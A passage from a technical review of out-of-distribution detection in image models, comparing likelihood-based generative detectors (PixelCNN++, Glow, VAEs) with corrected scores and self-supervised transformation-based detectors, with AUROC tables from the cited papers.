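Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) reached a similar conclusion with a different test in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*. They trained each detector on one dataset, set its cut-off with the help of a second and tested it on a third, so that it could not just learn to recognise the anomalies used for tuning. PixelCNN++ had surprisingly low accuracy and did worse than guessing in some settings. A plain autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds an image, beat PixelCNN++ on every dataset when they used its reconstruction error as the score. They flagged unusually low errors as well as unusually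 high ones, because some unfamiliar images are easier to rebuild than normal ones.

This study did not use images of house numbers, so it extends the evidence beyond the best-known pair. It reports accuracy at a fixed cut-off instead of AUROC, so some of the poor results may come from a badly placed cut-off rather than a bad ranking. The best method for larger images relied on a classifier trained on labelled data, and even its average accuracy was below 80%.

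*Are Generative Deep Models for Novelty Detection Truly Better?* (2018) looks at how researchers tune such detectors. Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl compared VAEs and GANs with nearest neighbours, a much older method that scores an example by its distance from the closest training examples. They used 35 datasets, none of them images, and scored anomalies by reconstruction error or by the output of the GAN's second network, so they did not test likelihood directly.

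Škvára and colleagues ranked six methods on each dataset, with 1 as the best rank. When they picked the settings that worked best on the test anomalies, the stronger of two GANs had an average rank of 1.99 and the VAE 2.07, against 3.94 for nearest neighbours. They then tried a more realistic procedure, which uses labels only for the 1% of examples that a detector scores as most anomalous. Nearest neighbours now came first with 2.14, while the VAE's average rank worsened to 2.93 and the GAN's to 4.30. The GAN had up to 450 combinations of settings and nearest neighbours had at most five, so the GAN had far more to gain from choosing settings on the test anomalies. They conclude that the generative models beat the older method only with many known anomalies, which real users seldom have.

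### Outlier exposure

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) provides another confirmation of the problem and an early remedy. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich trained PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10, then continued training it with a second set of images as examples of anomalies. They took these images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a varied collection of small pictures from the web, after removing everything that appears in the CIFAR datasets.

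Each step of the extra training compares a normal image with an outlier. If L(x) is the negative log-likelihood of an image and N is the number of pixels, the loss is

max{0, N + L(normal) − L(outlier)}.

The loss reaches zero once the outlier's negative log-likelihood exceeds that of the normal image by at least one unit per pixel. Until then, training pushes the two likelihoods apart. The loss settled within two passes through the data.

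The table shows the AUROC before and after. None of the test sets took part in the training.

| Anomalies | Likelihood alone | After outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 0.158 | 0.758 |
| CIFAR-100 objects | 0.524 | 0.685 |
| Photographs of textures | 0.694 | 0.888 |
| Places365 scenes | 0.748 | 0.893 |
| LSUN scenes | 0.764 | 0.909 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Two-valued noise | 0.442 | 0.565 |

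The first column shows two separate failures. The ranking is inverted on house numbers and close to random on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 is the near-OOD test, so a detector that responds mainly to low-level statistics has little information to separate it from CIFAR-10. The two-valued noise is hard to reconcile with the variance account. Its values are all at one extreme or the other, so it has more variance than any collection of photographs, yet PixelCNN++ assigns it a slightly higher likelihood than CIFAR-10.

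Outlier exposure improves every result that had room to improve, but it changes the test. The original model learned only from normal images, while the new one also learns from a large sample of what anomalies might look like. This sample serves as a rough version of q in the density-ratio argument. The choice of sample matters. In experiments with classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues found that a network learned to recognise new kinds of anomaly from varied real photographs, but not from normal images with added noise.

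Even after outlier exposure, PixelCNN++ would be hard to use as a detector. To catch 95% of house numbers, it has to flag 86.9% of normal photographs, down from 98.8% before outlier exposure. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, trained with human labels, reached an AUROC of 0.918 on house numbers before outlier exposure and 0.984 after it.

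## Why does likelihood favour the wrong images, and can a better score repair it?

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers also proposed corrected anomaly scores, most of which do not need the collection of stand-in anomalies that outlier exposure requires. These corrections usually keep the generative model and change how the score is computed from it. Each was based on an explanation of why a model assigns higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to the photographs it was trained on, and the explanations do not all agree.

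### Typical sets

A distribution can be densest where samples almost never fall. In a standard Gaussian with D dimensions, a sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of D squared values that average 1 each, so the distance is almost always close to √D. For D = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, √D is about 55.4, and nearly every sample lies between 53 and 58 units from the centre. The density at the centre is e^(D/2) times higher than at that distance, a difference of 0.72 bits per dimension, but the region near the centre has so little volume that samples almost never fall there. Statisticians call the thin shell that holds nearly all the probability the typical set.

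Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues suggested in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) that image models behave the same way. Their Fashion-MNIST model assigned its highest likelihood to an all-black image but never generated one. Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, did not generate house numbers either. House numbers might therefore occupy a region of high probability density but extremely small volume.

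For a neural network, nobody can work out the shape of the typical set, but its members share a property. For each of them, −log p(x) is close to the entropy H, which is the average of −log p over the distribution's own samples. The typicality test measures the difference for a batch of M images:

ε = | (1/M) · Σ −log p(xₘ) − H |.

A batch with a large ε is marked as anomalous, whether its likelihoods are unusually high or unusually low. Nalisnick and colleagues estimated H from the training images. To set the cut-off, they repeatedly drew batches of the same size from held-out normal images and chose the value of ε that 99% of them fell below.

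With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and every ten-image batch, while flagging 1% of normal batches. But users seldom have ten images known to come from the same source. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) applied the two-sided rule to single images. With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.16 to 0.69. It also lowered the AUROC for CelebA faces from 0.88 to 0.77, because faces have low likelihoods under that model and the one-sided rule handles them better.

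The test cannot work when anomalies and normal images have similar likelihoods. A PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST gives NotMNIST, a set of printed letters, almost the same range of likelihoods as Fashion-MNIST, so the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letters. The same happens when Glow is trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs.

Flows map images to a Gaussian whose typical set is known, so the test can check directly whether the distance of z from the centre is close to √D. With the CIFAR-10 model, this version flagged only 35% of batches of 25 house numbers, and with the Fashion-MNIST model it flagged no batches of MNIST digits. This is much worse than the Gaussian picture would predict, possibly because a trained flow does not map its normal images to an exact Gaussian.

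Wang and colleagues defended the general idea with a different test. They predicted each pixel value from earlier ones and kept the errors, which should be uncorrelated for normal images, like white noise. The test adds up the squared correlations between errors at fixed vertical distances, and a high total marks an anomaly. Even with a multivariate Gaussian as the generative model, the test reached an AUROC of 0.95 for house numbers against CIFAR-10. The Gaussian's own likelihood reached only 0.02, so the inversion does not require a deep network. Wang and colleagues also concluded that if linear correlations between pixels can separate two datasets, success on that pair is no evidence that a model captures content.

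### Estimation error

Zhang and colleagues reject the typical-set explanation, because they hold that house numbers have zero density under the true distribution and the model is wrong. They argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice, using the example of a biased coin that lands heads 75% of the time. After 100 tosses, the typical sequences have about 75 heads, so a run of 100 heads lies outside the typical set. Yet that run is the most likely single sequence, about 850 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of those sequences with it would keep the set the same size and slightly increase the probability it holds. The typical set's small size and high total probability are therefore not good reasons to exclude the run of 100 heads.

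Zhang and colleagues also show that if normal images and anomalies overlap, a bad model can outperform the true distribution at detecting anomalies. They treated a pretrained Glow as the true distribution, generated 40,000 images from it and trained a second Glow on those. The second model was clearly worse (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45), but it detected CelebA faces with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density. They regard this as a reason to doubt that the datasets overlap. It is weaker evidence against overlap than they suggest, because the density-ratio argument already implies that p(x) alone is the best anomaly score only for certain distributions of anomalies.

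If their account is right, a model can generate good photographs and still be very wrong about the likelihood of house numbers. Suppose there are a million possible normal images, all equally likely, and 100 possible anomalies. A model moves one ten-thousandth of the total probability from the normal images to the anomalies, spread evenly. Each anomaly then has a probability of 0.0001/100 = 10⁻⁶, slightly more than the 0.9999 × 10⁻⁶ of each normal image. But the average log-likelihood of normal images has fallen by only 0.0001 nats, and the model generates an anomaly only once in 10,000 images. Neither the test likelihood nor a look at the samples would reveal the error.

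The example carries over to photographs if smooth images are much rarer than textured ones. This is plausible, because there are only about 17 million single-colour images of any given size but vastly more textured ones. On this view, the typicality test works because it detects the overly high likelihoods that the model's errors produce. Zhang and colleagues admit that nobody can test their assumption that the datasets do not overlap.

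### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer an explanation that follows from a standard identity. Let q be the distribution of some set of test images and p the model. Then

E_q[log p(x)] = E_q[log q(x)] − E_q[log (q(x)/p(x))] = −H(q) − KL(q ‖ p).

The average log-likelihood of the test images depends on how badly the model fits them, which is the divergence, and also on how varied they are, which is the entropy. The same identity applies to normal images with distribution p*. Anomalies are therefore more likely on average whenever

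H(q) + KL(q ‖ p) < H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

The biased coin shows how a simple source can get a higher likelihood than normal data even when the model is perfect. Normal tosses have an entropy of 0.81 bits and zero divergence from the model, so their average log-likelihood is −0.81 bits per toss. A two-headed coin has an entropy of zero and a divergence of log₂(1/0.75) = 0.42 bits, so its tosses average −0.42 bits. The model fits the two-headed coin worse, but the coin's lower entropy more than makes up for this. Similarly, house numbers are smoother and less varied than photographs of animals and vehicles.

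Even if anomalies have a higher average likelihood than normal images, the likelihoods of individual images could overlap a lot. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to show that the chance of a random anomaly having a higher likelihood than a random normal image is at least 1 − σ²/μ², where μ is the gap between the two averages and σ² is the sum of the two variances. If the gap is four times σ, the chance is at least 93.75%.

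The identity also suggests a repair. If we subtract the log-likelihood of a second model r, the entropy cancels:

E_q[log p(x) − log r(x)] = KL(q ‖ r) − KL(q ‖ p).

This average is low for images that r fits better than p does. The typicality test lacks this property because it compares the likelihood of the test images with the entropy of the normal data, without accounting for the test images' own entropy.

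Nobody has measured the terms in this explanation, which weakens it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments, and entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. The identity holds for every model, however well it fits, so it cannot show that a particular failure is due to entropy rather than poor fit. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also accept that if the datasets do not overlap, a perfect model would have an infinite divergence from the anomalies and assign them zero likelihood. Real models assign them high likelihoods, so in that case poor fit must contribute to the failure.

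### Image complexity

A file compressor such as PNG produces short files for simple images and long files for complicated ones. In 2019, Serrà and colleagues used the length of the compressed file, L(x) in bits, to correct the likelihood:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

A higher S means a more anomalous image. S is a likelihood ratio in which the compressor serves as r, because a code of L bits corresponds to a probability of about 2^(−L). A simple image has a high likelihood but also a short file, so its simplicity does not lower S.

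The table shows the effect of the correction, using figures from *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021). It gives bits per dimension for a PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 and for the compressor FLIF. The last column is the difference, which is S divided by the number of pixel values.

| Images | PixelCNN | FLIF | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
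| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 4.19 | −1.07 |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.93 | −0.80 |
| CelebA | 3.33 | 4.44 | −1.11 |

PixelCNN alone ranks house numbers as the most normal of the three datasets. After the subtraction, they have the highest anomaly score, as they should, but the faces now look slightly more normal than the CIFAR-10 photographs. These averages fit the AUROCs that Serrà and colleagues published for PixelCNN++ with FLIF, which were 0.929 for house numbers and 0.535 for faces.

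In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions and Features*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) criticise the original evaluation for using training images as the normal examples. In their own tests with Glow trained on CIFAR-10, subtracting the PNG length raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.088 to 0.754. When they swapped the two datasets, the same correction lowered the AUROC from 0.983 to 0.744. A hand-built compressor measures complexity differently from a neural network, and the mismatch can worsen a ranking that was already good.

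### Background and local structure

Also in 2019, Ren and colleagues attributed the failure to the background. They treated an image as a background part and a semantic part, with p(x) = p(background) × p(semantic). Since the background covers much of the image, it can dominate the product. To cancel its effect, they trained a second model on randomly perturbed copies of the normal images. The perturbation should destroy the content but preserve the background statistics, so the ratio of the two models' likelihoods should mostly reflect content. They reported an AUROC of 0.997 for distinguishing MNIST digits from Fashion-MNIST images.

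Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh object that many images do not divide neatly into background and content, and that adding random perturbations has no clear justification. They propose separating local structure from everything else instead. They trained a full PixelCNN and a restricted model that predicts each pixel from only the 24 nearest pixels above and to the left. Images generated by the restricted model have plausible textures but show nothing recognisable.

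The restricted model did almost as well as the full one. On CIFAR-10 it needed 3.25 bits per dimension, against 3.12 for the full model, and on SVHN both needed 2.13. So even a model that uses only small patches assigns higher likelihood to house numbers than to photographs.

The ratio of the two models keeps the part of the likelihood that local structure cannot account for:

log p_full(x) − log p_local(x).

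The full model gains 0.13 bits per dimension over the local model on CIFAR-10, about 0.02 on CelebA and nothing on SVHN, so a low ratio is a sign of an anomaly. The AUROC rose from 0.113 to 0.969 for SVHN and from 0.602 to 0.949 for CelebA. The method needs no extra images or compressor, but the user has to choose the patch size. If the patch is too large, the local model becomes identical to the full one and the ratio is the same for every image.

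### How much of the likelihood concerns content?

Comparing full and local models gives a rough estimate of how many bits describe an image's content. A CIFAR-10 image takes about 9,600 bits at 3.12 bits per dimension, and modelling all the structure beyond small patches saves only about 400 of them, or 4%. Some of those 400 bits describe things other than content, such as lighting that is consistent across the picture. But small patches can also hold some content, such as fur or an eye.

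In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), Ho, Jain and Abbeel measured how much of a diffusion model's likelihood depends on detail too fine to see. Their CIFAR-10 model needed 3.75 bits per dimension to encode an image exactly. It used 1.78 of these to describe the image to within a typical error of 0.95 brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 255. The other 1.97 bits, more than half of the total, corrected that imperceptible error.

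Information theory sets an even tighter limit for object classes. Knowing which of ten equally common classes an image belongs to can save at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits on average, out of about 9,600. A training objective that counts every bit equally therefore improves little when a network learns the class, and a small error in texture can outweigh that gain.

### Architecture

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, trace the problem to the layers inside a flow. A coupling layer, the main building block of Glow and of an earlier flow called RealNVP, splits the values of an image into two parts, a and b. It leaves a unchanged and transforms b:

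b′ = (b + t(a)) · exp(s(a)),

where a small network computes the shift t and the scale s from a. The volume term of the likelihood is the sum of the s values, so training pushes them up. But a large scale also magnifies b + t(a), which moves the result away from the centre of the Gaussian and lowers the latent term. The layer can afford a large scale only when b + t(a) is close to zero, which means that −t(a) has to be a good prediction of b. An image therefore gets a high likelihood when the network can predict some of its pixels from the rest.

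In a common design, the pixels of a and b alternate like the squares of a chessboard. Every missing pixel then has known neighbours, and guessing a similar value works equally well for clothing, digits and house numbers. When Kirichenko and colleagues split the image into top and bottom halves instead, a flow trained on clothing still reproduced one half of a digit almost perfectly from the other. Neighbouring pixels don't provide enough information to do this. The flow succeeded because an earlier layer had already stored information about one half in the other, and a later layer used it.

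To block both shortcuts, they forced the small network to pass its information through a narrow layer. The flow then assigned lower likelihoods to MNIST digits than to Fashion-MNIST clothing. With faces as the normal images, the change helped, but house numbers still received slightly higher likelihoods than faces.

Flows can separate these datasets when trained to raise the likelihood of one and lower that of the other, as Kirichenko and colleagues showed. They also proved that for any density model and any finite set of anomalies, there is another model that gives every training image the same density as the first model does, but gives the anomalies a density as high as you like. Because the two models have the same likelihood on the training images, the design of the network must determine which one training finds.

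NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2020, but the meta-review asked for a clear statement that the findings concern a specific type of flow, and one reviewer considered some conclusions too general. The objection is reasonable, since PixelCNN and VAEs have no coupling layers yet fail on the same datasets.

Schirrmeister and colleagues argue more broadly that low-level features dominate the likelihood. They trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, and the models ranked images in almost the same order, with correlations above 0.96. In another experiment, they combined the frequency strengths of one image with the phases of another. The result looks like the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood correlated at above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the frequency strengths, and at below 0.05 with that of the image it resembled. The experiment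 is unusually direct evidence because it separates what a picture shows from its low-level statistics.

They also replaced Glow's convolutions, which favour local patterns, with fully connected layers. This worsened the likelihood, the usual measure of a density model, from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per dimension on Fashion-MNIST, but raised the AUROC for detecting MNIST digits from 0.15 to 0.81.

Kamoi and Kobayashi suggest another fault in the design of flows. A flow stretches a single-peaked distribution over the data but cannot split it, so if the data form separate clusters, some density remains in the gaps. They trained a flow on two separate clusters of points in a plane. Points in the gap had an average log-likelihood of −4.87, not far below the −3.25 of normal points. High-dimensional geometry cannot explain this error, because the data had only two dimensions. When the flow started from a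 two-peaked distribution instead, the average for points in the gap fell to −40.11.

### Flows on features

If low-level detail is the problem, one remedy is to remove it before fitting the density. Kirichenko and colleagues passed each image through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and fitted a RealNVP flow to the resulting 1,792 features. When they trained the flow on the features of house numbers or faces, the AUROC for detecting the other datasets was close to 1. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the AUROC for house numbers was 0.73, which is far from perfect but above 0.5, so the ranking was no longer inverted.

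The feature vector is more than half as long as the original image, so the reduction in dimensions alone doesn't explain the improvement. The improvement depends on features that EfficientNet learned from human labels on a large collection of photographs. The experiment shows that a density model can work when another network supplies a good representation.

Schirrmeister and colleagues looked for more abstract features inside Glow. Their model processes an image at three scales and adds up a contribution from each to get the log-likelihood. The last scale's contributions had an average correlation of 0.26 between models trained on different datasets, compared with 0.99 for the full likelihoods. When they combined the last-scale code of one image with the earlier codes of another, the result showed the object from the image that supplied the last-scale code. They therefore recommend using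 the last scale's contribution alone as the anomaly score.

They also tried a likelihood ratio between two Glow models, one trained on the normal images and a general one trained on 80 Million Tiny Images. This works best if the two models have the same architecture, because the ratio cancels the low-level part only when it affects both likelihoods in the same way. For house numbers against CIFAR-10, dividing by the general Glow's likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.939, but dividing by that of a general PixelCNN++ gave 0.166.

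### Local intrinsic dimension

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari et al., 2024) refines the idea of a region that is dense but small. It uses an image's local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which the image can change while remaining plausible under the model. A plain grey square can change in only a few ways, such as getting lighter or darker, while a photograph of a forest can change in many.

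Suppose that the model concentrates a small probability w on a sheet with d dimensions and thickness δ in each of the other D − d directions. If the sheet has area A, the density on it is roughly

w / (A · δ^(D−d)).

Suppose a model assigns a small probability to a thin d-dimensional sheet in the D-dimensional space of images. Halving the sheet's thickness multiplies the density there by 2^(D−d) without changing the probability. If d is small, the density can be very high even though the model almost never generates an image from the sheet. Kamkari and colleagues therefore flag an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high and its local dimension is low.

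This rule needs a second estimate from the same imperfect model, and it targets anomalies simpler than the normal images. There is no reason to expect a photo of an unfamiliar animal in the usual style to have a lower dimension than a photo of a familiar one.

### Ensembles and density of states

The Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC) is the correction that *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) helps to motivate. Many different densities fit the training images about equally well, and maximum-likelihood training returns only one of them, so its values for unfamiliar images are unreliable. Choi, Jang and Alemi had already proposed training several models and computing

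WAIC(x) = E[log p(x)] − Var[log p(x)],

where the average and variance run over the models. A low value marks an anomaly. They reported excellent results on house numbers, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not replicate them and pointed out that there is no rigorous argument for why WAIC should measure fit. Models with the same architecture may also agree on the same mistake.

Density-of-states estimation, which Morningstar and colleagues published in 2021, uses the generative model to compute several statistics of each training image, including its likelihood, and fits a second, simple density model to those values. An image is anomalous if its combination of statistics is rare, so the method does not need to assume in advance which likelihoods are anomalous. This extends the typicality test to several statistics at once but has the same limitation. Modelling the distribution of the statistics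 more carefully will not help if none of them reflects the content of an image.

### Which explanations conflict?

The explanations based on entropy, image complexity, background statistics and local structure are compatible and largely describe the same thing. A model can predict many pixels in a smooth image from their neighbours, so the image compresses to a small file and receives a high likelihood, and a collection of such images has low entropy. The corresponding repairs all divide the likelihood by that of a second model to cancel the effect of this predictability, and they differ in which second model they use.

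The explanations disagree mainly about what a perfect model would do. According to the typical-set explanation, house numbers could have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, so better training would not help and the anomaly score has to change. According to Zhang and colleagues, the true density of house numbers there is zero and the model estimates it wrongly. Entropy can explain an inversion under a perfect model only if the two distributions overlap, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's strongest claim, though not their mathematical identity, also conflicts with this estimation-error explanation.

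The explanations based on architecture fit well with estimation error, because they describe which errors a network tends to make. Local intrinsic dimension is neutral, because it describes the density a model has learned, whether or not that density is correct.

Wang and colleagues take the failure of a plain Gaussian as a reason not to blame deep networks. But a Gaussian is a very poor model of photographs, so its failure is just as consistent with estimation error. A Gaussian captures only averages and correlations between pairs of pixels, so its failure also fits the view that low-level statistics cause the inversion. That view has the strongest evidence in this debate, because experiments have changed low-level statistics and content separately. It may be impossible to find out whether the true density of house numbers is exactly zero.

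### The CIFAR-100 test

House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in smoothness as well as content, so a repair can succeed on them by correcting for smoothness. It can't do so on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD test. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) collects earlier results for four of the corrected scores. The table combines these results with those of Schirrmeister and colleagues for Glow. All the models were trained on CIFAR-10, and the figures are AUROCs.

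| Anomaly score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.088 | 0.517 | Schirrmeister and colleagues |
| Ratio to PNG | 0.754 | 0.573 | Schirrmeister and colleagues |
| Ratio to a Glow trained on Tiny Images | 0.939 | 0.668 | Schirrmeister and colleagues |
| Density of states | 0.955 | 0.571 | Barkley and colleagues |
| Typicality | 0.870 | 0.548 | Barkley and colleagues |
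| WAIC | 0.143 | 0.532 | Barkley and colleagues |
| Likelihood ratio (Ren and colleagues) | 0.064 | 0.520 | Barkley and colleagues |

The very low figures for WAIC and the likelihood ratio on house numbers contradict the original papers, but there is no such dispute on CIFAR-100, where every method does badly. The best AUROC, 0.668, comes from the only method in the table that uses a large extra collection of images. It falls to 0.528 when the datasets are swapped, so that CIFAR-100 is normal and CIFAR-10 anomalous. Even with batches of 150 images, the typicality test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches. Raw likelihood is already close to random on this pair, so there is little for a correction to recover.

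The class lists of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no entry in common, although some come close, such as CIFAR-10's trucks and CIFAR-100's pickup trucks. Nalisnick and colleagues nevertheless excuse their result by describing CIFAR-10 as a subset of CIFAR-100, and Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh left the pair out of their experiments because, they said, the datasets share classes. The overlap cannot be large enough to explain results near 0.5, because Barkley and colleagues reached 0.970 on the same pair with a simple distance measure on the features of a large frozen encoder, without any class labels for the CIFAR-10 images.

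## How do self-supervised detectors work, and how far ahead were they?

*Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations* (Golan and El-Yaniv, 2018) appeared in the year the failure of pixel likelihoods became widely known, and introduced a detector that uses an ordinary image classifier instead of a model of pixels. The classifier is trained to recognise how a program has flipped, shifted and rotated a picture. An image counts as an anomaly if the classifier's outputs for it look unusual.

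### The geometric-transformation method

The method starts from a fixed list of transformations. Each one combines a horizontal flip (yes or no), a horizontal shift (none, or a quarter of the image's width left or right), a vertical shift (none, or a quarter of its height up or down) and a rotation (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). This gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 72 combinations, including the one that leaves the image unchanged.

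The program applies all 72 transformations to every normal image and labels each result with the transformation that produced it. One class of CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images, so the classifier gets 360,000 labelled examples. It learns to output a probability for each transformation.

To score a new image x, the detector transforms it in all 72 ways and runs the classifier on each version. Let y(Tᵢ(x)) be the list of probabilities for the version produced by transformation Tᵢ. The simplest score is the average probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer:

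n(x) = (1/72) · Σᵢ [y(Tᵢ(x))]ᵢ.

A higher value means a more normal image, so the anomaly score is −n(x).

The main version of the method also uses the probabilities of the wrong answers. For each transformation, Golan and El-Yaniv collect the classifier's outputs on the normal training images and fit a Dirichlet distribution to them. This is a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one. The score of a new image is the sum of its 72 log densities under these distributions. Without the terms that are the same for every image, it becomes

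n(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (αᵢⱼ − 1) · log [y(Tᵢ(x))]ⱼ,

where αᵢⱼ are the fitted parameters.

Suppose the normal images are symmetric, so flipping doesn't change them and the classifier gives "flipped" and "not flipped" a probability of 0.5 each. A Dirichlet distribution with both parameters equal to 10 describes such outputs. For one version of a normal image, the sum is 9 · (log 0.5 + log 0.5) = −12.5. If an anomaly gets 0.95 for the correct answer and 0.05 for the wrong one, its sum is lower, at −27.4, so the detector flags it. The simple average would instead rate the anomaly as more normal, because 0.95 is higher than 0.5.

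The Dirichlet score is itself a likelihood. If we treat the classifier's 72 outputs as independent, which Golan and El-Yaniv admit is usually wrong, the score is the log density of those outputs under a model fitted to normal images. The method therefore still follows Bishop's rule of rejecting low-density inputs, but it estimates the density of a network's outputs instead of that of pixels.

This density model contributes a good deal to the results. In *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*, Bergman and Hoshen (2020) reran the method without the Dirichlet fit, and the AUROC fell from 0.860 to 0.816 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.935 to 0.798 on Fashion-MNIST. Golan and El-Yaniv, however, describe the simple average as only slightly worse.

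### One-vs-rest results

Golan and El-Yaniv used the same 72 transformations on four datasets. For CIFAR-100, they grouped the 100 classes into 20 broader ones. The table gives the average AUROC over all classes.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric transformations | 0.860 | 0.787 | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.648 | – | – | – |
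| One-class SVM on pixels | 0.620 | 0.626 | 0.928 | 0.517 |
| One-class SVM on autoencoder codes | 0.624 | 0.631 | 0.917 | 0.525 |
| Energy model | 0.609 | 0.588 | 0.866 | 0.516 |
| GAN | 0.553 | 0.547 | 0.884 | 0.494 |
| Autoencoder with Gaussian mixture | 0.531 | 0.505 | 0.518 | 0.477 |

The energy model is a network that outputs a negative log density up to an unknown constant. The GAN detector uses reconstruction error.

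The new method's advantage was greatest on photographs of cats and dogs, where every baseline performed close to chance. These images were also the largest in the study, at 64 × 64 pixels. On CIFAR-10, the new method led the best baseline by 21 points (a point is 0.01 of AUROC). The support vector machines did badly on photographs even though Golan and El-Yaniv gave them an advantage by choosing the settings that worked best on the test anomalies.

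On Fashion-MNIST, the lead over a support vector machine on raw pixels was less than one point. The clothing in this dataset is centred on a black background, so comparing pixels probably works well enough. Golan and El-Yaniv also computed the area under the precision-recall curve with normal images as the target. The support vector machine on autoencoder codes did better than their own method on this measure, averaging 0.698 against 0.673.

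None of the baselines was a flow or an autoregressive model, so the table does not compare the new method with Glow or PixelCNN. *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) later listed results for two other likelihood models on the CIFAR-10 test, with average AUROCs of 0.618 for PixelCNN and 0.583 for a VAE. On these figures, the geometric method was ahead of PixelCNN by 24 points and of the VAE by 28. PixelCNN's AUROC was 0.995 with automobiles as the normal class but 0.340 with ships, and its average would be 0.576 without automobiles.

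### When the method works

Golan and El-Yaniv suggest that the method works when the classifier can identify the transformations on normal images but does so less reliably on anomalies. They illustrated this by training classifiers on single MNIST digits with only two transformations to tell apart.

| Normal digit | Anomalous digit | What the classifier must tell apart | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
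| 8 | 3 | Original and mirror image | 0.646 |
| 3 | 8 | Original and mirror image | 0.957 |
| 8 | 3 | Original and copy shifted by 7 pixels | 0.919 |

A classifier trained to detect flips in images of 3s learns which way the digit faces. Given an 8, which looks almost the same in a mirror, it has no good basis for an answer, and its uncertainty signals an anomaly. A classifier trained on 8s can learn little from flips, but it can learn from shifts because a shifted 8 is easy to recognise.

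The same problem occurs with photographs. *Attention Map-guided Two-stage Anomaly Detection using Hard Augmentation* (2021) points out that birds and airplanes fly in varying directions, so rotated pictures of them resemble unrotated ones. These were two of the harder classes for Golan and El-Yaniv, with AUROCs of 0.781 for birds and 0.747 for airplanes, compared with 0.957 for automobiles and 0.955 for horses. The support vector machine on autoencoder codes did just as well on airplanes.

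The method also does worse when the normal class is varied. When the normal class was CIFAR-100's non-insect invertebrates, which look quite different from one another, it reached only 0.580, compared with 0.650 for a support vector machine on raw pixels.

### Rotation prediction and GOAD

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, tested a simpler pretext task, rotation prediction, which averaged 0.833 on the one-vs-rest CIFAR-10 test. They then added vertical and horizontal shifts and had the network predict the rotation and each shift separately, rather than choose among all their combinations. The average rose to 0.901.

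That was better than the 0.873 of a classifier trained with outlier exposure. Training the rotation-and-shift network on the outlier images as well raised its score to 0.956.

Detection was harder on larger photographs. On 30 classes from ImageNet, rotation prediction alone averaged 0.653. Hendrycks and colleagues raised this to 0.857 by also training the network to recognise shifted and resized images, and by adding self-attention layers, which let it compare distant parts of an image. The outlier-exposure classifier scored only 0.561 on the same classes.

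Bergman and Hoshen identified a weakness in all such classifiers. The probabilities always sum to one, so the classifier must divide them among the known transformations even when the input resembles nothing in the training set. It may then be confident for no good reason. Their alternative, GOAD, maps each transformed image to a feature vector f and computes a centre c for each transformation by averaging the vectors of normal images. The probability of transformation m is then

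P(m) = exp(−‖f − cₘ‖²) / Σₖ exp(−‖f − cₖ‖²).

This formula alone would not solve the problem. Suppose there are two transformations and an anomaly lies far from both centres, at squared distances of 100 and 105. The formula still gives the nearer one a probability of 0.993. GOAD therefore adds a small constant ε to each exponential. Since exp(−100) is about 10⁻⁴⁴, a constant of one in a million is far larger than both terms, and both probabilities become 0.5. For normal images close to a centre, the constant makes almost no difference.

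With the same 72 transformations, GOAD averaged 0.882 on CIFAR-10 and 0.941 on Fashion-MNIST without any Dirichlet fit.

### Contrastive detectors

Contrastive learning replaces the question "which transformation?" with "which two pictures came from the same photograph?" A program makes two altered copies of each photograph by cropping, mirroring and changing colours. The network turns each copy into a vector. For a copy with vector z whose partner has vector z⁺, the training loss is

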